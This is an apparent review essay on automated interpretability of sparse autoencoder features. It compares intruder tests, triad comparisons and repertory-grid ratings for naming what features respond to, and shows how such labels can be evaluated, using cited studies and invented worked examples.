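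Claude Sonnet 3.5 did the same task, and its scores for the 56 features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with people's. The scores of four larger models, including Claude, agreed closely with one another (correlations of 0.85 to 0.91) and slightly less with people's (0.77 to 0.84). The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was right only 27% of the time. For 40 features, two people's scores correlated with each other at 0.87 and with Claude's at 0.86 and 0.69, although each person saw only three to five sets per feature.

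These correlations mean that people and models find the same features easy, but they may use different clues. The intruder's marks are on random words, so a judge could sometimes pick it out because "the" and "of" make no sense as marked words, without working out what the other four passages share. This may partly explain why the model's intruder scores correlated better with fuzzing, which also uses marks (0.74), than with detection, which doesn't (0.59).

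A judge looking for the odd one out has fewer plausible but irrelevant distinctions to choose from among five passages than among three. Suppose that half of all passages mention a person, and that this has nothing to do with the feature. This property would single out the wrong passage 50% of the time in a set of two active passages and one intruder, but 25% of the time in a set of four active passages and one intruder.

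Paulo and Belrose also tried replacing the judge with a small embedding model, which turns each passage into a vector, and checking whether the vectors for the active passages lie close together. This takes much less compute, but the scores correlated at only 0.48 with the human ones, probably because the vectors reflect the whole passage and contain little information about which words are active.

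### Weak examples as intruders

In a second version of the test, all five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different part of the activation range. If a feature only indicates whether a property is present, strong and weak examples should look alike, and a judge should do no better than guessing. If it measures the degree of some quality, such as formality, a judge should be able to pick out the odd passage when the activation levels are far apart, whether that passage has the higher or lower activation.

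The results fit neither pattern. Llama 3.1 70B was right 51% of the time when four passages had the strongest activations and the intruder had the weakest, but only about 13% of the time with four weak passages and a strong intruder, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because the strong example shows the pattern most clearly, so it looks like the most typical member of the group. The weak examples may seem to have little in common, leading the model to pick one of them instead.

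Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these features can't be both all-or-nothing and limited to one meaning. They also saw no clear evidence of features that work as scales. The five-point ratings in a repertory grid rely on weak examples having less of the same quality as strong ones. If weak examples often contain something else, ratings on a good construct could predict strong activations well but not weak ones. But the evidence comes from one judge and the autoencoders of one small language model.

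### A rule that does as well as the judge

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applies intruder detection to sparse autoencoder features from Boltz-1, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and each feature is active at particular positions in the chain. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, received four stretches of protein that strongly activated a feature and one intruder. It also received the protein's name and notes about known sites nearby.

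Claude, acting as the judge, averaged 34.3% accuracy over 5,640 trials, and 17 of the 141 features reached the pass mark of 50%. Jedryszek and Crook then replaced Claude with a fixed rule that compared only which amino acids were highlighted in each stretch. The rule was right 36.3% of the time, and 16 of the same 17 features passed with it.

Claude may therefore have done little more than notice, for example, that histidine was highlighted in four stretches and another amino acid in the fifth. A feature can represent the type of amino acid, but a judge can recognise that type without understanding what that part of the protein does. Jedryszek and Crook recommend using intruders with the same highlighted amino acids as the other stretches. Language-model tests have a similar weakness, since an intruder chosen at random usually differs from the other passages in many ways.

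The token limit also had a large effect. On 20 control features that responded to a single amino acid, Claude was right 17% of the time with 16 tokens and 97% of the time with 512. A low score can mean that the judge had too few tokens to work out its answer.

Jedryszek and Crook tested descriptions in a separate second step. Claude read stretches that activated a feature and described them in one sentence, and the researchers turned each sentence into a prediction. For example, if a feature responds to amino acids that hold zinc in place, it should be active at known zinc-binding sites more often than on the same amino acids elsewhere. For the 17 features that had passed, every claim about the type of amino acid held up, but only 11 of the 16 testable claims about its surroundings did. Some of the other five may be true, since a few of the tests had little data.

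Claude could find the intruder for a feature and still give an unsupported explanation of what the feature responds to. Conversely, one feature failed the intruder test with a score of 42%, but its activations matched known zinc-binding sites well.

### Choosing between two images

Earlier studies of image models gave people a simpler choice. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested feature maps, which are sets of units that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image. One side of the screen showed images that produced the highest activations, and the other showed images that produced the lowest. Participants then picked which of two new photographs would activate the feature map more strongly.

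Ten participants were right 92% of the time when given photographs as examples, and 82% of the time when given synthetic images generated to produce strong activations. Without any examples, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

A second experiment with 23 people varied the examples. Accuracy was 73% with a single strongly activating photograph and 91% with nine photographs from each end of the activation range. Adding more photographs and including ones with low activations both helped, and three participants said the low-activation photographs were important to their decisions. This is direct evidence that contrast helps people recognise what a feature responds to. People who knew about image networks did no better than people who didn't.

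Participants could be highly accurate even when no one could describe the pattern. When Borowski and colleagues looked through the images afterwards, they were often surprised that participants had chosen correctly, and they could not explain how people had done it. Some participants said their first gut feeling was more reliable than careful thought, at least with the synthetic images.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the test with more than 1,900 people and 767 units from nine models. Accuracy with photographs was about 80% for every model, and neither larger models nor more training data improved it.

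The two photographs in these trials had the most extreme activations in the collection. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues made the choice slightly harder by using photographs from around the 99th percentile instead, and accuracy fell sharply. With synthetic examples, it fell almost to chance. The units people found easiest in the original test did not reliably stay easy. People seem to have learned what the most extreme images looked like and struggled with less extreme ones, which is also the weakness of labels written from top activations.

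### Naming what two of three have in common

Zou, Chaudhuri and Kalai (2015), in *Crowdsourcing Feature Discovery via Adaptively Chosen Comparisons*, asked people for words as well as a choice. They wanted names for the ways in which items in a collection differ, such as "smiling" or "wearing glasses" for faces. (In this study, a feature is a property of the items rather than part of a neural network.)

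The usual method is to show people one item at a time and ask for tags. When ten workers tagged ten clips of a man using sign language, they produced 33 tags about his beard, his clothes and his gesturing. Every tag fitted all ten clips, so none distinguished one sign from another.

Zou and colleagues instead showed three items and asked what two of them shared that the third lacked. They didn't ask what made one item different from the other two, because the answer might apply to that item alone. They also thought people would more readily name a quality that two items have than one that both lack. For example, people would be unlikely to mention that two people aren't wearing green scarves. Zou and colleagues never asked for an opposite, so their question would suit features whose second pole is only an absence.

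Random triads often produce the same answers. In the sign-language clips, 60% of answers were about whether the man used one hand or two. When a set has equal numbers of men and women, three quarters of random triads contain both, so "male" or "female" is an easy answer to most of them.

The adaptive algorithm avoids this repetition:

1. It shows a worker a triad that no known feature separates, and the worker names a new one.
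2. Other workers mark which items in the whole collection have that feature.
3. The algorithm drops every triad in which exactly two items have it, then picks another from those that remain.

Once the algorithm has learned the features "male" and "female", it shows three men or three women, so the next answer has to name a different feature. The marks for which items have which features fill a table that is in effect a repertory grid with ticks and crosses.

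Zou and colleagues prove that using earlier answers to choose each new triad can save many questions. One of their models is a tree in which every group splits into two smaller groups. If the tree has $M$ features, the adaptive algorithm needs exactly $M$ questions, because two items in any triad share a branch that the third does not, and each answer reveals a new feature. An algorithm that fixes its triads in advance needs at least $M^2/12$ questions to have an even chance of finding every feature, or at least $M^3/24$ if people always name the broadest distinction.

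For 100 features, these formulas give 100, about 830 and about 42,000 questions. The difference is so large because a narrow feature such as "bird" may appear only when both birds in the collection are in the same triad. If people prefer broad answers, the third item must also be closely related to the birds, such as a fish, because with a pen they would say "natural" or "animal".

The second model assumes that features are independent of one another. If each item has a given feature with probability $p$, the probability that exactly two items in a random triad have it is

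$$q = 3p^2(1-p)$$

With unlimited items, the adaptive algorithm needs at most $M/q$ questions on average, and fixed triads need at least $1/(1-q)^{M-1}$. For 20 features that each occur in half of the items, $q$ is 3/8, so the adaptive algorithm needs at most about 53 questions on average and fixed triads need at least about 7,600. The bound for fixed triads applies when everyone notices the features in the same order. If people notice different things first, several of them can each name something new from the same triad.

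Rare features remain difficult to elicit with random triads. If a property occurs in 1% of passages, only about three random triads in 10,000 will contain exactly two passages that have it. Someone naming a known network feature can avoid this problem by choosing two passages that activate it.

In the experiments, each method had a limit of 35 questions for each of three collections of 100 items. The table shows how many distinct features each method found, averaged over two runs. A feature counted if it separated at least 10% of the items from the rest and differed from every other feature on at least 10% of the items.

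| Method | Sign-language clips | Faces | Ties, tiles and flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive triads | 24.5 | 25.3 | 19 |
| Random triads | 12.5 | 18.7 | 14 |
| Adaptive pairs | 11.5 | 14.5 | 10.5 |
| Tags for single items | 9 | 13 | 12 |

Adaptive triads found roughly twice as many features as adaptive pairs. Part of this gap comes from the stopping rule, because the algorithm stopped once its features separated every pair, which soon happened with only a few features. Random triads also found more features than adaptive pairs, though only one more for the sign-language clips. Choosing the triads adaptively mattered at least as much as using triads instead of pairs.

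Three items are not always enough, because Zou and colleagues prove that for any group size, some collections have a feature that people might name only if they compared a larger group. Their experiments counted useful distinctions among the items but did not require anyone to find the one that predicted a network's activations. The results support using triads to get many candidate names, which a researcher would then have to test.

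### From choices to dimensions

Psychologists have collected far more triads without asking for names. In *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) showed people photographs of three objects and asked which was least like the other two. They used 1.45 million answers about 1,854 objects to work out what people seemed to be comparing.

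They gave each object $i$ a list of numbers $x_{if}$, one for each dimension $f$, with no negative values. The similarity between two objects is the sum of the products of their numbers, and the most similar pair in a triad is the most likely choice:

$$S_{ij} = \sum_f x_{if}x_{jf}, \qquad P(\text{pair } i,j) = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}}+e^{S_{ik}}+e^{S_{jk}}}$$

A computer adjusts the numbers to predict people's choices as well as possible, with a penalty that keeps most of the numbers near zero. Like features in a one-sided autoencoder, these dimensions measure how much of something an object has, with no opposite pole.

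The third object can change which pair people choose. Suppose that a tomato scores 2 for food and 0 for drink, milk scores 1 and 2, wine scores 0 and 2, and a table scores 0 for both. These numbers are invented, but the example follows one from Zheng and colleagues. The tomato and milk have a similarity of 2. If the third object is the table, the probability of pairing them is $e^2/(e^2+1+1)$, or 0.79. If the third object is wine, the probability falls to 0.12, because milk and wine have a similarity of 4.

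The method found 49 dimensions. They predicted 64% of choices on new triads, close to the 67% maximum that any method could reach because people disagreed with each other. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) extended the collection to 4.70 million choices from 12,340 people and found 66 dimensions. Some of the new dimensions separated qualities that the original 49 had combined, such as "green" and "plant-related".

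The larger study also measured how often people gave the same answer when they saw a triad again. The repeat came after 16 to 20 other triads, and the best possible accuracy was 86%, compared with about 68% across different people. Some people may have remembered their first answer, but much of the disagreement seems to come from people noticing different things.

The people in these studies chose an object without giving a reason. Other people later named each dimension by looking at the objects with high values on it. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, 12 people did this for an image network. They saw rows of images, from the most important for a dimension down to the 32nd percentile, and provided up to five labels.

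In *Neural and behavioral signatures of the multidimensionality of manipulable object processing*, Almeida, Fracasso and colleagues (2023) came closer to asking for a construct. They showed 43 people ten objects from each end of a dimension and asked what best explained the difference. The dimensions came from having people sort 80 tools and household objects into piles, rather than from triads. People labelled most dimensions fairly consistently, such as kitchen versus office, but for one visual dimension the most common label had only about 20% agreement.

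Other participants learned from feedback to sort some of the objects along each dimension, and most could then sort objects they had not trained on. Their answers tended to fit less well on the later dimensions, which also had less agreement about names. The ability to use a distinction seems to go with the ability to name it, though imperfectly.

In *A data-driven investigation of human action representations*, some people named a dimension with a pair of opposites, such as "nature vs home", without being told to. The researchers kept only the first label in each pair, so their analysis left out the contrast, which Kelly would have recorded.

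Language models can do the same task. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million triad choices from models, covering the same number of objects, 1,854, and derived 66 dimensions from them. These were stable and easy to interpret, and they grouped objects much as people do. Xinhua (2025) reported that models trained on images as well as text agreed better with human choices. Researchers can name the pattern in the models' choices, but a model may not give the right reason for any one choice.

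### Do models give the same answer twice?

A model can answer the same prompt very consistently but still change some of its choices when the items are reordered. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which repeats seven political science studies, one model repeated 493 pairwise comparisons and picked the same winner 98.6% of the time. Reversing the order of the two items changed its choice in about 9% of cases. It tended to favor the second item in one study but had almost no overall preference for either position in another, so a correction based on one question might not work for the next.

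Order can matter much more when the choice is difficult. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four models each compare 1,200 pairs in both orders. When the models had to pick a winner, reversing the order changed the result for 24% of pairs with the most consistent model and 53% with the least consistent. A judge that picked at random would change its answer 50% of the time.

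People also judge similarity differently depending on which item comes first. *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (2024) tested eight models on pairs of countries, and only Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 showed a significant order effect in the same direction as people. All three of these studies used pairs. A triad can be ordered six ways, so position has more chances to influence a model's answer.

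Models may also choose differently among three items than among more. In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025), a model had to find the odd one out among objects where one had a unique shape and another a unique color. It almost always chose one of these two, and either was a reasonable answer. Its preferences were fairly steady with four or more objects, but with three it chose the unique shape more often, and the difference between its choices for pictures and for text descriptions reversed. The researchers found no reason for this in the model's answers. If the same happens with passages of text, triads could favor some kinds of distinction for reasons unrelated to the feature.

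A full grid needs ratings as well as choices. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) tested whether different kinds of question reveal the same underlying similarities among 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. People listed each item's properties, chose which of two items was more like a third, or rated how similar pairs of items were.

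For people, the three methods produced similar maps of the 30 items. The map from triads accounted for 96% of the variation in the map from property lists and 72% of the variation in the map from ratings. GPT-3 and two other language models resembled people fairly closely on individual tasks, but their answers to different tasks agreed less with one another than people's did. These models are now several generations old, and newer ones may be more consistent. If they aren't, a model could name a sensible distinction in a triad and then rate the passages on a somewhat different one.

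Consistency helps when a model rates passages but is a drawback when the model is meant to suggest new names. A model that answers a triad the same way every time resembles a crowd in which everyone notices the same thing first, and Zou and colleagues found that kind of crowd the hardest to learn from. Asking the model about the same triad again adds little, so new names have to come from new triads or a different model.

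## How would features be named with triads and a grid?

No published system appears to name a neural network's features with triads and a grid. The closest is the crowdsourcing algorithm of Zou and colleagues, which searches for any property that divides a collection, without matching that property to activations. The procedure proposed below adds this matching. Its parts already exist, but nobody seems to have tested them together.

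1. Choose passages from the whole range of a feature's activations, plus some on which it is silent.
2. Arrange them in triads of two active passages and one silent passage.
3. For each triad, ask an explainer how the two active passages are alike, then how the third differs. Don't show it any activations.
4. Merge answers that mean the same thing.
5. Have a model rate every passage on every remaining construct.
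6. Compare each row of ratings with the activations.
7. Keep the construct that fits best, or two if the feature has two meanings.
8. Write a label that gives the likeness, its contrasts and the range of passages it covers.

### Nine passages

Suppose that a feature is active on time limits, but nobody knows this yet. A researcher picks six passages that activate it and three that don't. (The feature and all the numbers in this example are invented.)

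| | Passage | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| A | Applications must reach us by 5 March. | 9 |
| B | The tenant shall pay within thirty days. | 8 |
| C | Return this form no later than Friday. | 7 |
| D | Your library books are due on Monday. | 5 |
| E | Finish your homework before dinner. | 4 |
| F | We have ten minutes to catch the train. | 3 |
| X | The treaty was signed on 5 March 1820. | 0 |
| Y | The tenant shall keep the garden tidy. | 0 |
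| Z | We usually have dinner at seven. | 0 |

The silent passages are essential, because people rarely mention something that all the elements share. *Exploring the Design Space of Aesthetics with the Repertory Grid Technique* (2020) gives the example of a grid of charts all drawn in black, which is unlikely to produce a construct about colour. If the explainer compared only passages A to F, it might distinguish official deadlines from casual ones, but it would have no reason to point out that all the passages involve deadlines.

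All three silent passages here resemble the active ones, since X has a date, Y has an obligation and Z has a time of day. Random silent passages are easier to find and less likely to contain the property by accident, so a real run should probably include both kinds.

### Nine triads

Nine passages can form 84 triads. Of these, 45 have two active passages and one silent passage (15 active pairs times 3 silent passages). A balanced design needs only 12 triads to cover every pair of passages exactly once, and if the three silent passages form one of the 12, the design looks like this:

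ADX, AEZ, AFY, BDZ, BEY, BFX, CDY, CEX, CFZ, ABC, DEF, XYZ

Only the first nine are the kind wanted, so the researcher can drop the other three. Each of the nine includes one of the three strongest passages (A, B or C) and one of the three weakest (D, E or F). An explainer therefore can't answer with a similarity found only in the strongest examples, a common fault of top-activation summaries.

The researcher tells the explainer which two passages belong together. Kelly left this choice to the client, but here the activations determine the pair. Zou and colleagues point out that one open question about three items is equivalent to three questions with the pair fixed, so if the explainer chose the pair, many answers would have nothing to do with the feature.

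In the standard prompt, Paulo and colleagues mark the active words and list their activations. If two passages in a triad had marks and the third had none, the explainer could easily describe that difference instead of one in meaning. Leaving out the marks avoids this, but the explainer must then work out which words matter. That is manageable with passages of seven or eight words and harder with 32 tokens, so the researcher may want to trim each passage to the words around its highest activation.

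### From nine answers to five constructs

The explainer might answer as follows:

| Triad | How the two active passages are alike | How the third differs |
|---|---|---|
| ADX | Official deadlines | A past event |
| AEZ | Something must happen by a certain time | A habit |
| AFY | There is limited time to do something | A duty with no end date |
| BDZ | Obligations with a time limit | No obligation |
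| BEY | They give a time for finishing a task | An open-ended duty |
| BFX | They give a length of time | A date |
| CDY | They name a day of the week | No day |
| CEX | They tell someone to do something | A description of the past |
| CFZ | Time is running out | A routine |

Every answer is true of its triad, but four of the nine miss the property that the feature responds to. For example, "They name a day of the week" accurately describes what C and D share and Y lacks.

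Five answers (AEZ, AFY, BDZ, BEY and CFZ) all amount to "sets a time limit", so they become one construct, and five constructs remain. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) uses a second model call to group differently worded answers under shared names. The researcher should keep the original wording of the contrasts, because it will be useful for the label.

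The most frequent answer at this stage may be wrong. An explainer may mention some properties often simply because they are easy to notice, and the right answer could come up in only one of nine triads.

### Ratings and the choice of a construct

A rater now sees each passage alone, without its activation, and rates how well each of the five likenesses fits it, from 1 (absent) to 5 (clearly present). A rating of 1 means only that the likeness is absent, since this feature is one-sided.

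| Construct | A | B | C | D | E | F | X | Y | Z | Correlation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets a time limit | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Official deadline | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Tells someone to do something | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Names a day of the week | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
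| Gives a length of time | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

The first measure is the correlation between a row and the activations, worked out in the same way as for the grid of six texts. For "sets a time limit" it is

$$r = \frac{49}{\sqrt{100 \times 28.2}} = 0.92$$

"Official deadline" has a correlation of 0.90, very close to that of "sets a time limit", because the strongest passages happen to be official. But it gives the homework and train passages, which activate the feature, the same rating as the three passages that don't. The difference between the constructs is clearer in AUROC, which is 1.0 for "sets a time limit" and 0.83 for "official deadline" when ties count as half. A researcher who used only the correlation could easily pick the narrower construct by accident.

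The result also depends heavily on using the sentence about the tenant's garden as Y. If Y had been an unrelated sentence, such as a football score, its rating for "tells someone to do something" would have been 1 instead of 5. The correlation for that construct would then have risen from 0.67 to 0.92, the same as for the right answer.

However, nine passages are too few for a final decision. A construct unrelated to the feature would reach a correlation of 0.67 or more about one time in 40, so at least one of 20 such constructs would do so about 40% of the time. Constructs from triads also tend to score higher on the passages they came from, because the explainer chose them to separate active passages from silent ones. The researcher should therefore rate the leading constructs again on new passages.

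If "sets a time limit" still ranks first, the label might be "Time limits for doing something, official or everyday, but not past dates, routine times or open-ended duties". The exclusions come from the contrasts in the triads. "Official or everyday" comes from the grid, which shows that the similarity holds for weak activations as well as strong ones.

### Features with two meanings

In the image network ResNet-50, neuron 136 activates most strongly on pictures of snow and skiing, and less strongly on pictures of dogs. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) found that earlier methods identified the neuron's response to snow but missed its response to dogs.

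A grid could miss them too. Suppose a text feature has the same nine activations as before, but A, B and C are about snow and D, E and F are about dogs. If the ratings are 5 where a topic is present and 1 elsewhere, "about snow" has a correlation of 0.85 with the activations, while "about dogs" has a correlation of exactly zero because the average activation on the dog passages is 4, the same as the average for all nine. The dog row would therefore look worthless to a researcher who checks each row separately.

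The researcher should predict the activations from both rows together. "About snow" alone explains 72% of the variation. Adding "about dogs" raises this to 96%, because the prediction can now be 8 for snow, 4 for dogs and 0 for anything else. The researcher should therefore choose the second construct by how much it improves on the prediction from the first.

The triads need to change as well. In the list above, every triad pairs a strong passage with a weak one, so the explainer would always have to name what a snow passage and a dog passage have in common. It might produce no answer or a vague one like "outdoor scenes". Swapping B and E throughout the list solves much of this problem, because four of the nine triads then have two passages on the same topic, with two triads about snow and two about dogs. Since a researcher can't know in advance whether a feature has two meanings, it seems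 safer to mix strong and weak passages at random, even though both active passages will be strong in a few triads.

### The nearest existing methods

Oikarinen and Weng already use a table of concepts and inputs to explain neurons in image networks. They start with a long list of possible concepts, which includes 6,800 English nouns, and use the image-and-text model SigLIP to estimate the probability that each concept is present in each image. They then predict the neuron's activation on image $x$ as a weighted sum:

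$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\,P(c_i \mid x)$$

Here $c_i$ is a concept and $w_i$ is its weight. A regression that favours small numbers of concepts picks out promising ones. A search then adds these one at a time, stopping when another would barely improve the explanation or when there are ten. For one neuron, the explanation begins with 2.78 times "snowmobile", 2.60 times "ski" and 1.97 times "sled".

They fit the whole range of activations because the strongest examples account for little of a neuron's effect on the network's answers. They removed each neuron of ResNet-50 in turn and measured how the answers changed. The 15 images with the highest activations, out of 50,000, accounted for 0.26% of the total effect, and the top tenth accounted for only 31%.

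The predictions for ResNet-50 had an average correlation of 0.38 with the true activations, twice the 0.19 of the best earlier method. Across five networks, the averages ranged from 0.22 to 0.50. But when Oikarinen and Weng replaced ResNet-50's real activations with the predicted ones, the explanations scored only 0.07, on a scale where 0 is no better than always using the average activation and 1 is perfect. Weighted lists of nouns evidently leave out most of what these neurons do.

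Their table is much like a repertory grid with supplied constructs. The list can include concepts that no explainer would propose after reading nine passages, and SigLIP can rate thousands of them with little compute. But a list of nouns contains nothing like "a time limit for doing something", so a feature that responds to such a pattern would be described as a weighted sum of "calendar", "rent" and "homework". Triads would be useful mainly for such features. Oikarinen and Weng also use one version of SigLIP to find explanations and another to test them, because a single model could make the same error about a concept both times. For the same reason, it makes sense to use different models as the explainer and the rater in a grid.

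HypotheSAEs, which Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, also combines labels with a regression, but uses the regression only to choose which features to name. The method looks for properties of a text that predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. The regression predicts that outcome from a sparse autoencoder's activations.

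The naming step is closer to a grid. Movva and colleagues give GPT-4o ten texts that activate a feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and prompt it to name a concept that is present in the first group and absent from the second. They repeat this to get three candidates, use a smaller model to check each one against 200 texts, and keep the one with the highest F1. Because they contrast strong activations with weak ones, the prompt includes no texts on which the feature is inactive. Bouanani and colleagues also wrote candidate labels in one step and chose among them in another. The proposal is new mainly in the source of its candidates, since both of these methods get them from prompts that show whole groups of examples at once.

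### The number of model calls

For the nine passages, the procedure takes 20 calls, compared with one for a top-activation summary. It uses nine for the triads, one to merge the answers, nine for the ratings and one to write the label.

This count assumes that the rater judges a passage on all five constructs in a single call. *Adaptive Discovery of Interpretable Audio Attributes with Multimodal LLMs for Low-Resource Classification* (Yoshimura and Kashima, 2026) does the same with recordings of speech and other sounds, asking ten yes-or-no questions about each recording at once. A separate call for each construct would take 45 rating calls instead of nine, for a total of 56. Separate calls might still be worth the money if a rater's answer about one construct influences its answer about the next, which would make the rows look more alike than they are.

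The two approaches differ less in the amount of text than in the number of calls. If every prompt has about 200 tokens of instructions and every passage has 32 tokens, the 20 calls use roughly 6,000 input tokens, and a single prompt with all nine passages uses about 500. Rating another 40 passages before the final choice would bring the total to about 17,000. Paulo and colleagues estimate the same number for testing one label by detection on 100 passages, a test that many researchers run anyway.

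Most of that money is spent on ratings. When Movva and colleagues labelled 20 features for a collection of speeches in Congress, the model calls cost $1.29. Leaving out the check on the candidates reduced this to $0.15, but that check makes it possible to reject a bad construct, so leaving it out is a poor way to save money.

A researcher could also use fewer triads by stopping once the best construct predicts the activations well on new passages. Until then, the next triads should contain the passages it gets most wrong. Yoshimura and Kashima choose their examples in a similar way over ten rounds, making recordings that the current attributes misclassify more likely to appear in the next comparison. Their method beat asking the model directly on three of four tasks (for instance, 72% against 69% at recognising happy speech), although a simple classifier on audio embeddings did better than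 both on the other-sounds task and on coughs. *GenZ* (2025) warns that showing a model the items with large errors is much less informative when the target has many dimensions, but that problem doesn't arise here because an activation is a single number.

### Could one prompt do the same job?

A serious objection to this method is that a single prompt can show the explainer all nine passages, in an active group and a silent group, and ask what separates them. Every passage in the triads is already in this prompt, so the triads can't add any information. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, already uses such prompts.

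A triad also leaves far more room for accidents. Suppose an explainer might notice any of 50 irrelevant properties, and each of them occurs independently in 20% of passages. The expected number that fit every active passage shown and none of the silent ones is

$$50 \times 0.2^{\,m} \times 0.8^{\,n}$$

for $m$ active and $n$ silent passages. This gives 8 for a pair with one of each, 1.6 for a triad, and less than 0.002 for a prompt with all six active and all three silent passages. The second active passage is a real advantage over a pair, but the full prompt removes nearly every accidental answer before the explainer begins.

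The proof by Zou and colleagues that three items are not always enough uses a deliberately awkward collection. A similar case here would have six misleading properties, each of which fits five of the six active passages and no silent ones, with a different passage missing each time. In a triad with A and D, four of the misleading properties would fit as well as the right one. Across all six active passages, only the right property would fit. Ratings would expose the misleading properties later, but if the explainer always noticed one of them first, the right property would never enter the grid.

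The best reply is that having information in a prompt is different from using it. Arnaudo and colleagues tested this on 200 invented cover letters for a software job, in which they had planted 16 properties such as years of experience and open-source work. In their method, a model compares letters two at a time, names the properties on which they differ and says which letter has more of each. A statistical model then works out a score for every letter on every property. If $\Delta$ is the difference between two letters' scores on property $k$, the probability that the explainer mentions that property is

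$$P(\text{mention}) = \sigma\big(\log(2\cosh \Delta) + \gamma_k\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The number $\gamma_k$ accounts for the explainer mentioning some properties more often than others. With $\gamma_k = -2$, the explainer mentions a property 21% of the time if the letters are equal on it, and 73% of the time if their scores differ by 3, so leaving a property out is evidence that the letters score similarly on it. Another term corrects for any bias toward the first or second letter in the prompt.

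This method recovered all 16 properties. GPT-5.4 recovered 13 when it read all 200 letters in one prompt and proposed a list. The comparisons cost $3.45 and the single prompt cost $0.26, but spending the difference on repeated scoring didn't recover any more properties, because the three missing ones were not on the list.

Very small comparisons seem to have brought out properties that the larger ones did not. The statistical model was not the main reason for the difference, because the properties from the pairwise comparisons still recovered 15 of the 16 when Arnaudo and colleagues had a language model score each letter directly, as a rater does in a grid. Dividing the work was not enough by itself either, since asking several models to read random subsets of the letters recovered only 12.

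The reply is weaker for features than it looks from these numbers. Arnaudo and colleagues blame the poor result on divided attention and long prompts, and a prompt with two hundred letters is very long. Twenty passages of 32 tokens are only 640 tokens, which a current model can read easily. They also wanted to list everything that distinguishes the letters, whereas a feature usually needs one name. The gain on real data was also small. For online debates, 16 properties from pairwise comparisons predicted which of two replies had changed someone's mind 62.1% of the time, compared with 59.9% for 42 properties that a model proposed from a sample and 59.3% for reply length.

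Triads could be useful even if each one is a worse question than the full prompt, because there are nine of them. Suppose the full prompt finds the right property for 60% of features and a single triad finds it for only 20%. If the nine answers were independent, at least one would be right 87% of the time ($1 - 0.8^9$), and the grid would then have to pick it out. But three independent answers to the full prompt would include the right one 94% of the time, so the advantage of triads depends on how much the answers vary. A model that reads the same nine passages three times will probably repeat itself, while each triad shows it a different set of passages.

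A researcher can use both the triads and the full prompt. The full prompt can serve as a tenth question, which takes one extra call, and its answer can go into the grid as another row. If "sets a time limit" came only from the full prompt, it would still rank first in the ratings.

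## How could one tell whether the labels are better?

Researchers who write labels by contrasting passages will probably want to test them the same way. But the test passages may resemble those in the explainer's prompt, so a label can score well by listing exclusions drawn from that prompt. Random passages that don't activate the feature avoid this problem, though a precise label scores little better on them than a vague one.

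### One pair of labels, three tests

Suppose the feature for time limits has two candidate labels. The top-activation summary is "dates, times and deadlines", and the label from triads is "time limits for doing something, but not past dates or routine times". A scorer reads 50 active passages and accepts 46 with the broad label and 43 with the precise one, because some weak examples are hard to recognise as time limits. It also reads three sets of 50 silent passages. (All the numbers are invented.)

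| Silent passages | Wrongly accepted, broad label | Wrongly accepted, precise label | Balanced accuracy, broad | Balanced accuracy, precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Near, chosen as for the prompt | 35 | 10 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Near, chosen by another rule | 35 | 25 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

With random passages, the precise label scores slightly lower. With near passages chosen in the same way as those in the prompt, it leads by 22 points, because many of them are past dates and routine times, which the label explicitly excludes. The last row uses passages that the exclusions don't cover, such as "The film lasts two hours", and the lead shrinks to 7 points.

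The precise label does better in both near tests, and its exclusions are true. But a researcher who ran only the middle test would overestimate the label's general advantage by a factor of three.

### What the usual scores reward

Random passages where a feature is inactive are a weak test of its label's precision, partly because, as Paulo and colleagues point out, most features are active in less than 0.1% of text.

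Balanced accuracy can be high even when a label is too broad. If a feature is active on 100 of 100,000 passages, and a label fits all 100 but also fits 100 others, half of the passages it picks out are wrong. Its balanced accuracy is still 0.9995, because it correctly excludes 99,800 of the 99,900 silent passages. F1, which combines precision and recall, is only 0.67. But F1 would usually miss the problem too in a test with 50 active and 50 random silent passages, because the label would fit a silent passage in only about one test in 20.

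Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked 18 measures for this kind of weakness. They started with the correct concept for a neuron, then made it either twice as broad by adding random inputs or half as broad by removing some. A reliable measure should give the altered concept a lower score. The table shows how often some of the measures did so on real neurons:

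| Measure | Score fell when the concept was too broad | Score fell when the concept was too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0% | 99% |
| Balanced accuracy | 54% | 99% |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 60% | 88% |
| Precision | 100% | 46% |
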